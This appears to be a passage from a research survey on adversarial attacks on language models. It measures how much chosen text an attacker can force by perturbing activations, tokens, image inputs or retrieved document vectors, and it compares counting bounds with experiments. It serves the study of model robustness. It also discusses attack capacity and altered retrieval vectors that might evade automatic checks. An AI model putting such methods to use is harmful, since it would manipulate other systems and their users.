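The same bookkeeping gives a law for other attacks. Suppose the attacker controls a share f of the numbers in each of a vectors, and one perturbation has to work in n different contexts at once, each with its own target text. This last condition applies Fort's multi-attacks on images to text. The attacker then has f × a × d × p input bits and needs n times as many output bits, so the longest text that the attacker can fix in each context is

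t_max = κ f a / n.

If χ is the same for all models, κ should also be proportional to d.

### Experiments on eight language models

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025), the version that appeared at the ICLR conference, covers eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Fort drew both the context and the target text at random from the vocabulary, so the model's knowledge of language could not help. The attack adds a perturbation to the activations of the first *a* tokens, just after the model turns tokens into vectors. For each target length, Fort ran a gradient-based search for 300 steps to make the target text more probable.

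Success here is the share of target tokens that the model predicts correctly, and t_max is the target length at which a fitted curve of success falls to 50%. The model predicts each token after receiving the correct earlier tokens of the target, even if it got some of them wrong. So a κ of 24.2 means that about half of the model's predictions are wrong at that length, not that it would write 24 chosen tokens without a mistake.

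The last two columns of the table give t_max divided by the number of attacked vectors, first for one vector and then for the largest number Fort tried, which is in brackets. If the linear law were exact, the two columns would match.

| Model | d | κ | χ | Tokens per vector, one vector | Tokens per vector, most vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 | 24.6 | 21.6 (16) |
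| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 41.0 | 27.1 (8) |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 64.7 | 65.4 (8) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 | 124.2 | 113.8 (8) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 | 123.7 | 104.4 (8) |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 31.7 | 51.1 (4) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 | 81.9 | 97.5 (4) |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 | 29.3 | 23.2 (8) |

The law is a good approximation for most of the models and almost exact for Pythia-410M. Phi-1 exceeds the prediction most, with four times as many vectors fixing 6.5 times as many tokens, and Pythia-160M falls furthest below it, with eight times as many vectors fixing only 5.3 times as many. The effects of f and n also fit the law. On Pythia-1.4B, twelve combinations of f, a and n, including control of only an eighth of one vector, lay close to a single line.

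The claim that χ is constant is weaker. The paper's abstract gives a range of about 16 to 25, but only the Pythia models fall in or near it. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same activation length, vocabulary and number of parameters, yet χ is 49.0 for one and 26.8 for the other, so something other than dimension must account for the difference. Within the Pythia family, going from 1.4 to 2.8 billion parameters lengthens the activation vector by a quarter but lowers κ by about a fifth. Still, from the smallest Pythia to the largest, κ increases only about four-fold, while d increases five-fold and the number of parameters 40-fold.

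The attack also weakens when the target is far from the attacked vector in the text. On Pythia-70M, Fort put random tokens between the two. Up to about 100 tokens made no difference, but 2,000 tokens reduced κ to about 8. The attacker controlled the same number of input bits throughout, so that number limits how strong the attack can be but doesn't fully determine its strength.

### What the experiments decide

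Fort's examples rule out the class-count version, at least as a claim about which classes an attacker can reach. In one example, changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in a vector made a model complete "1 + 2 =" with "turtle", one of about 50,000 possible classes. The few-coordinates argument of 2019 requires one more free coordinate than there are classes, so it would also have required about 50,000 coordinates.

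The version stated in bits still holds, and the example fits it. Twenty-five numbers contain 400 bits and one token takes 15.6, so there are about 26 input bits per output bit, which is close to the values of χ in the table.

But some of the support is weaker than it looks. Fort plotted all the successful attacks by input and output size, and none lies above the line where χ equals 1. Fort presents this as agreement with the theory. But the count of possible vectors already guarantees that random texts above that line are almost never reachable, so any experiment would have given this result whether or not the regions border one another as the hypothesis describes.

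The linear law has a similar weakness, because it would hold for any system in which each vector carries a fixed amount of information to the output. For example, twice the disk space stores twice the text, and the geometry of class regions doesn't explain that. The experiments are good evidence that information limits how much text an attacker can choose, but they don't show that the same limit explains why a slight change to a photograph of a cat makes a classifier label it as guacamole.

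### Replacing tokens instead of activations

Users of a language model normally supply tokens and have no access to activations. A token is one of V choices, so it holds log₂ V bits, while an activation vector holds dp bits. If χ were the same for both kinds of attack, the multiplier for tokens should be log₂ V / (dp) times the multiplier for activations. For Pythia-70M, that ratio is 15.6/8,192, or about 0.002.

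Fort tested this with random contexts of 40 tokens. The search went through the first a tokens one by one, tried all 50,304 replacements at each position and kept the best. The table gives the number of replaced tokens at which the attack reached 50% success.

| Target tokens | Replaced tokens needed | Target tokens per replaced token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 33.4 | 0.120 |

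On average, each replaced token fixed about 0.12 target tokens. Dividing by 24.2 gives 0.005, which is 2.6 times the predicted ratio. This is good agreement for a theory with no adjustable numbers, given that the two attacks differ about 200-fold in strength. However, the comparison covers only one small model and targets of at most four tokens. The search also never revised earlier replacements, so a better search might need to replace fewer tokens, which would put the measured ratio even farther above the prediction.

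For tokens, χ is about 8.3, well below the 21.7 for activations. One explanation is that the model can't use all 16 bits of each activation number, because the last few bits change the number so slightly that they may never affect the output. If only six bits per number were usable, a vector in Pythia-70M would hold 3,072 bits and its χ would be 8.1, close to the value for tokens. Fort also thinks the usable precision is probably lower than 16 bits but did not measure it, so six is a value chosen to make the two results agree. Training may also explain the difference, since models are trained on tokens, and most of the activation vectors that an attacker can construct never occur in training.

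### Replications with a single trained vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) ran nearly the same experiment to study text compression in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They put one trainable vector in front of a text, left the model unchanged and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text. They used the same upper limit as Fort, d × p / log₂ V tokens, and counted a text as stored only if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly. They made their random texts from words drawn from a list of 100,000.

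| Model | Fort, random tokens, 50% correct | Kuratov and colleagues, random words, 99% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 36 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 70 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 128 | 139 |

The second column has the stricter standard, so its numbers should be lower, all else being equal. Two differences probably raise them. Uncommon words consist of several tokens, and the later tokens are easier to guess from the first. Fort's search also stopped after 300 steps, which may have been too early. Even so, the results for two of the three models are within about 10% of each other, which is close for two independent set-ups.

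Here too, the number of tokens that could be stored grew nearly linearly with the number of vectors. Kuratov and colleagues stored 2,016 tokens in 32 vectors with Pythia-160M, almost the longest text the model can handle, and 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors with Llama-3.2-1B. The method also worked on Mamba models, whose architecture differs from that of the other models in the study. *Memory Tokens*, another 2025 paper, reports the same basic effect. One optimised vector makes an unchanged model regenerate a chosen text word by word, and the length of the vector is an important factor in how well this works.

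The finding that χ is constant did not replicate. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 activation numbers, like Pythia-1.4B, and a vocabulary of 128,256. Its upper limit is 1,931 tokens, and one vector stored 316 tokens of random words, which makes χ about 6, compared with about 15 for Pythia-1.4B by the same method. The newer models of this size used more of the available capacity than the older ones. The share of capacity in use fell with model size among the Pythia models and rose among the Mamba models.

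### Surprising texts cost more

A χ of 6 is too low if the tokens of random words are partly predictable, because fixing a predictable token takes fewer than log₂ V bits. Kuratov and colleagues also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removes. On random words, the vector removed 2,265 bits for Llama-3.2-1B, or about 14 input bits per output bit, and 1,108 bits for Pythia-1.4B, or about 30 input bits per output bit. By this measure, Llama, the newer model, is still about twice as easy to control.

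This measurement also improves on the bit version of the hypothesis. A vector for Llama-3.2-1B could store 512 tokens from a novel but only 316 tokens of random words. The vector removed nearly the same amount of uncertainty in both cases, 2,120 bits for the novel and 2,265 for the random words. The figure for fan fiction published after the model's release was 2,214 bits, so the model was not just recalling novels from its training data.

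The attacker is therefore limited by how improbable the chosen text is under the model, which is a better measure of the output space than the number of possible texts. The number of possible 316-token texts is the same whether the attacker wants a page of a novel or a list of random words. If the model assigns the chosen text probability q, fixing it takes about log₂(1/q) output bits. This equals t log₂ V only if the model assigns equal probability to all tokens at every step. In the isoperimetric proofs of 2018, too, the number of classes mattered only through the probability of each class.

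### The missing limit on size

None of these experiments tests whether adversarial examples are near, because the attacker could change the activations by any amount, whereas Fort defines an adversarial attack on an image as a small perturbation. In the "turtle" example, the largest of the 25 changes was 8.2 and their combined L2 length was about 17.7. The 2023 preprint listed perturbations of limited size as future work. The conference version omits both that suggestion and the picture of neighbouring regions.

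Whether 8.2 is large depends on the scale of the activations, and one way to judge that is by the distance between token vectors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives these distances for BERT-tiny, a small language model with 30,522 tokens. In the L∞ norm, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, and the smallest is 0.030. The same paper studies perturbations of 0.001 to 0.002, which are far too small to turn one token into another. Fort's largest change is 77 times BERT-tiny's median distance. The two models may use different scales, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a perturbation of this kind could well be larger than the change from replacing the token.

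The vector that a search finds may not be the nearest one either. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) notes that in the compression experiments, vectors trained for the same text from different random starting points often end up far apart. The region for a single text must then either stretch over long distances or consist of several pieces. In both cases, part of it may be much closer to an ordinary activation than the vector the search found.

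*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved step by step from the activations of one prompt to those of another, just after the first layer, and recorded how the model's output changed. The output barely changed for long stretches, then switched abruptly. The path between two prompts typically crossed only one such boundary, and the boundaries were sharper in larger and better-trained models. The long stable stretches suggest some robustness, but an attacker wouldn't choose the direction from one prompt to another, or a random direction.

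Researchers have also attacked language models with perturbations of limited size for other purposes. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) limits the L∞ size of changes to the vectors of a question and searches for changes that make the model's written reasoning faulty while its final answer stays correct. Such an attack can succeed with any of a vast number of faulty explanations rather than one exact text, so it provides little evidence about how distance depends on output bits.

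A direct test would fix the perturbation's size, vary the length of the chosen text and record how often the attack succeeds. The formula for a typical chosen class under random scores, √(2 ln K / D), gives a distance of 21% of the input vector's length for one token out of 50,304 in 512 dimensions. If texts of four tokens behaved like classes with random scores, which is a large assumption, the distance would be 41%. By this formula, the distance grows gradually, in proportion to the square root of the text's length, and no threshold separates outputs with adversarial neighbours from outputs without them.

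## 2023 to 2026: how much chosen text an input can force from a language model

Ordinary users of a language model control tokens, not activations, so a short prompt contains far fewer bits than a long output. This difference alone proves that, for most long texts, no short prompt can force the model to produce them.

### Counting reachable texts

Suppose an attacker chooses *a* tokens of the input, the rest of the input stays fixed, and the model always picks the token with the highest logit. Each choice then leads to exactly one output, so the attacker can produce at most V^a different texts. There are V^t texts of t tokens, so the reachable share is at most

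V^a / V^t = V^(a − t).

If the vocabulary were "yes", "no" and "maybe", an attacker who controlled one token could produce at most three of the nine two-token texts. The Pythia models have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so an attacker who controls ten tokens can produce at most about 10^47 of the 10^94 possible 20-token texts. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so training can't change this limit.

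Sampling tokens at random changes little. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, point out that if no prompt produces a text under deterministic decoding, no prompt gives it a probability above 50% under random decoding. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if the product exceeds 1/2, each token's probability does too, and deterministic decoding would choose the same tokens. An attacker may accept a much lower probability, but the probabilities of all outputs to one prompt add up to 1, so at most a million of them can have a probability of one in a million or more. Accepting one-in-a-million odds raises the reachable share in the example from 10^−47 to 10^−41.

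The limit disappears once the attacker controls as many tokens as the output contains. A user who can type the whole text can often get it back by asking the model to repeat it.

### Why the limit protects less than it seems to

Nearly all the unreachable texts are strings of unrelated tokens, which few attackers would want. The experiments with stored novels showed that prose takes far fewer bits per token.

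In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) made Pythia-1.4B reproduce passages from novels, which averaged 430 tokens. This required removing 1,639 bits of uncertainty in total, or about 3.8 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for a random token. At this rate, a 20-token passage takes 76 bits, and at most 2^76, or about 10^23, texts can be that probable. The attacker has far more prompts than this, 10^47, so a counting argument can't rule out forcing any of these passages until they reach about 41 tokens. This estimate is rough because the opening words of a text are harder to predict than the later ones.

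The limit weakens further as models get better at predicting prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results of Kuratov and colleagues imply that a token of a novel takes about 3.1 bits, while a random token from the model's larger vocabulary takes 17.

Counting also doesn't prove that a suitable prompt exists. When Fort replaced input tokens to the smallest Pythia model, forcing each bit of output took about eight bits of input. If the same rate held for prose, ten input tokens would force only about five tokens of a novel. Fort measured that rate on random targets of at most four tokens, so the rate for prose could be quite different.

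### Forcing one chosen token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, which studies how inputs steer a system. A language model's reachable set contains every output that some prompt can produce when the rest of the input is fixed. In the main test, the fixed part was a Wikipedia excerpt of 8 to 32 tokens. They searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, when placed before the excerpt, made the model output a chosen token next.

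| Chosen token | Share reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | over 97% for all three models |
| One of the 75 that the model rated most likely | at least 85% for all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking | 46% for Falcon-7b |

These shares are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. Falcon-7b has 65,536 tokens, so a ten-token prompt contains 160 bits and the one-token target only 16. The failures therefore can't be explained by a shortage of possible prompts. Tokens that can never have the highest logit probably don't explain them either, since the 2022 survey found such tokens to be rare. The result for evenly drawn tokens is close to that of Fort, who had to replace about 12 tokens to force one random token half the time, although the two studies used different models and contexts.

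In the table, a token's original probability seems to affect whether a short prompt can force it. But among the evenly drawn tokens that Bhargava and colleagues could force, prompt length hardly depended on that probability. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how long a prompt must be to force a single token.

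Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. Each controlled token can shift the layer's output by at most γ. If the fixed text shifts the output by more than k × γ in a direction perpendicular to the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct it. γ shrinks as the fixed text grows, because the layer divides its attention among more tokens. A complete model has many layers with other operations between them, so the theorem doesn't give a limit for the model's final output.

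### Exact texts from one vector

An attacker who controls a vector instead of tokens can force far more text. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Kuratov and colleagues stored up to 1,568 tokens from novels in a single trained vector, and up to 792 tokens of random words. As with the smaller Llama model, the vector removed nearly the same amount of uncertainty in both cases, about 4,900 bits for the novels and 4,500 for the random words.

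In experiments, the same pattern appeared across texts of many lengths. Each model has a threshold, measured in bits. If the model's total uncertainty about a text is below the threshold, one vector can make the model reproduce the text. Above the threshold, the vector removes a roughly constant number of bits of that uncertainty.

Kuratov and colleagues, like Fort, gave the model the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. In normal use, a model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the 1,568-token experiment and found 99.96% of tokens correct by the original measure but 40% in free generation. The standard deviation of the free-generation result was 49 percentage points, which suggests that the model reproduced some texts almost completely and most of the others hardly at all. In a related test, the errors were concentrated in the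 first two tokens, where one mistake can disrupt everything that follows.

They then measured how long a text could be if the model had to reproduce every token in free generation. The last column gives results for a variant of their search.

| Model | Kuratov and colleagues, 99% correct | Tarasov and colleagues, exact | Exact, variant search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 430 | 500 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | not tested | 335 | 957 |
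| Gemma-3-4B | not tested | 214 | 697 |
| Qwen3-4B | not tested | 512 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | not tested | 774 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,438 | 1,697 |

Even under the stricter standard, one vector can make a model write more than a thousand chosen tokens without a mistake. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on the search. For Pythia-1.4B, the exact texts are almost three times as long as those in the earlier study, and for SmolLM2 and Gemma, the variant search roughly tripled the length again. Published capacities are therefore lower bounds, and some apparent differences between models may come from how well the search suited each model.

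The capacity depends on more than the size of the vector. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, but Llama reproduced almost twice as much text. Tarasov and colleagues also cut Qwen3-8B down to its first one, two, four or eight layers, keeping the vector the same length and briefly retraining each version. The shortened models reproduced 119, 180, 304 and 625 tokens, while the full 36-layer model reproduced 774. With SmolLM2, however, the eight-layer version did better than the full model.

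The set of vectors that produce a given text cannot grow as the text gets longer, because every vector that produces 200 tokens exactly also produces the first 100. In a flat slice through the activation space of a Llama model, Tarasov and colleagues found that the area of nearly perfect reproduction shrank as the text grew from 100 to 1,000 tokens. Even so, searches that started from the same point but ran at different speeds ended far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) reports that the vectors for one text form a connected region, but in a different set-up, where two vectors produce hundreds of tokens in one pass. If the region is also connected for single vectors, it is a single piece that stretches over long distances.

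### Comparing the bound with measurements

Meyer and colleagues refined the counting bound for vectors. They assume that each number in a vector lies between −r and r and that the model can't distinguish numbers within the same interval of width ε. The attacker then has at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable inputs with m vectors of d numbers each. Most texts become unreachable once their length exceeds

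m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln V.

This is the earlier bit count, with log₂(1 + 2r/ε) usable bits per number instead of the full 16. It also predicts that the reachable length is proportional to the number of vectors.

They tested this on Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 models, using 20 texts for each combination of length and number of vectors. A text counted as a success only if the model reproduced it exactly in free generation. With one to five vectors, the success rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model stayed high up to a certain text length and then fell sharply. That length grew almost perfectly linearly with the number of vectors.

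In its simplest form, the bound was 8 to 20 times the measured length. After the researchers allowed for the shape of the space that activations occupy and for the unequal sizes of token regions, it was still 4.6 to 10.8 times the measured length. The bound is looser than these ratios suggest, because the measurements used passages from novels. The bound concerns the share of all possible texts, almost all of which are random. Random texts failed at shorter lengths in the same experiments, so the gap for them must be wider.

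The paper also derives a limit for prompts of any length and illustrates it with a copying task. Models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens did so almost perfectly, then failed abruptly on longer strings. The limit probably does not explain these failures. Its formula raises a number greater than 1 to the power of at least d, which is in the hundreds or thousands, so the limit is vastly larger than any string in the test. More likely, the models did not learn to copy strings longer than those in their training.

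### One text or any of many

All of these experiments treat each text as its own class. An attacker who wants a harmful answer usually doesn't need exact wording, so the target is a large set of texts, any of which would be enough.

In the dog example, the set of harmful answers corresponds to the "dog" class and each exact text to one breed. The nearest input that produces some harmful answer is at least as near as the nearest input that produces a particular one, so exact-text experiments overestimate the difficulty for an attacker who would accept any of them.

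Forcing an exact text takes more bits than forcing any answer in a target set, and the difference grows with the length of the output. Suppose the model has a probability of 2^−30, about one in a billion, of giving some answer in the target set. If each sentence of the answer has eight equally likely wordings, forcing an exact text takes 3 more bits per sentence.

| Sentences in the answer | Versions | Bits to fix one version | Bits to get any version |
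|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2^30 | 60 | 30 |
| 20 | 2^60 | 90 | 30 |
| 40 | 2^120 | 150 | 30 |

The right-hand column stays the same because the number of acceptable texts grows at the same rate as the number of possible texts. It can even grow faster. If an answer counts as harmful whenever it contains a certain five-token phrase, that phrase can start at 496 positions in a 500-token output, so the share of random texts that qualify is almost 500 times as large as for a five-token output.

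For this attacker, K is 2 rather than the number of possible texts, because the language model and a judge who labels each answer "harmful" or "harmless" together form a two-class classifier, however long the answers are. The important quantity is the probability of the harmful class, which training a model to refuse lowers without changing V or t.

By contrast, an untargeted attack on exact text is too easy. Suppose that adding a space to a prompt changes each output token with 1% probability, independently of the others. A 200-token answer then stays identical only 13% of the time. Most of the changed answers may mean the same as the original, and nobody would call the extra space an attack. Researchers have to group texts with the same meaning into one class and count only changes between classes to make the untargeted case meaningful.

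### Testing a property of the text

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) group texts by a measurable property, such as length or a formality score between 0 and 1. They divide the scale into cells and ask which cells a user can reach in conversation with the model. All texts in a cell count as the same output.

Cheng and colleagues' method draws inputs at random and records which cells the outputs reach. With ten cells, 528 samples are enough to state with 95% confidence that every cell the outputs missed has a probability below 1%. The calculation requires no knowledge of the model. They found that control was fragile and varied widely between models and tasks. In one example from *Controllable AI* (2026), Gemma3-4B could not reach most of the formality range when it received corrections to the formality of its text over five turns but no examples to imitate.

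Ordinary requests may therefore fail to reach even a large set of acceptable texts. The result's guarantee covers only inputs drawn at random from the tested distribution, so it doesn't show that an attacker would fail, although *Controllable AI* describes the missed range as provably unreachable. An attacker looks for rare inputs. Drawing tokens evenly from the Pythia vocabulary, for example, produces a particular ten-token prompt with probability 10^−47, so 528 samples would almost certainly miss it.

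### What counts as near for tokens

None of this shows that the input that forces a text is close to an ordinary one. For tokens, the simplest measure is the number of edits, which plays the role of the L0 norm. An input of n tokens has

C(n, k) × (V − 1)^k

neighbours that differ in exactly k places, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose the places. With 40 tokens and the Pythia vocabulary, there are about two million neighbours at one replacement. That is 21 bits, enough by counting to choose one random output token but not two. Ten replacements give 186 bits, enough for at most 11 random tokens. Fort's search needed about 12 replacements for just one, so actual control is much weaker than counting permits.

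The number of edits can be a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Replacing "safe" with "unsafe" in "The drug is safe in pregnancy" reverses the meaning with one edit, while rewriting the sentence as "Pregnant women can take this medicine" changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. Adding a short prompt can also be a large change. In the main test by Bhargava and colleagues, ten added tokens made up between a quarter and over half of the whole input.

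An attacker might also have to preserve the meaning of the request. If a sentence has two acceptable wordings at each of ten places, the attacker can choose among 1,024 versions, which is 10 bits of choice. With deterministic decoding, these versions can produce at most 1,024 different next tokens, or 2% of the Pythia vocabulary. Ten freely chosen tokens, by comparison, contain 156 bits. The constraint is therefore severe for a short request, but much less so for a long document with hundreds of places to reword. Even a few bits may be enough if the target is a set of answers the model was already fairly likely to give.

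Distance between token vectors is a poor substitute for either measure. Perturbations as small as those studied in BERT-tiny never turn one token into another, so a proof that a model withstands them doesn't cover any edit a user can type.

### Images and retrieved documents

Many language models also accept images. Fort notes that some convert an image into vectors and insert these among the text vectors. An attacker can then make small continuous changes to the image, as with an image classifier, and measure them with the same norms.

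If each of the 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet-sized picture can move by up to four steps in either direction, each has up to nine possible values. That gives the attacker about 477,000 bits, some 3,000 times as many as in ten tokens. By counting alone, that would be enough to choose 30,000 random output tokens. Most of these small differences may have no effect on the model's output, so the count doesn't prove that a faint perturbation can force even a short text. But it doesn't rule out forcing an output of ordinary length, since such an output has fewer bits than the perturbation can carry.

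Some systems also retrieve documents from a database and give the model their vectors instead of their text. Fort points out that whoever controls such a database can set the vectors directly. No one reads the vectors, so the relevant limit is whether an automatic check would detect that one differs from those of genuine documents. The effects of an altered vector might be easier to notice. When Tarasov and colleagues placed a trained vector before exam questions, the model's score fell to almost zero, while a random vector hardly affected it. An attacker who can write a document but not change its vector controls only tokens, so the limit of V^a applies, where a is the document's length in tokens.
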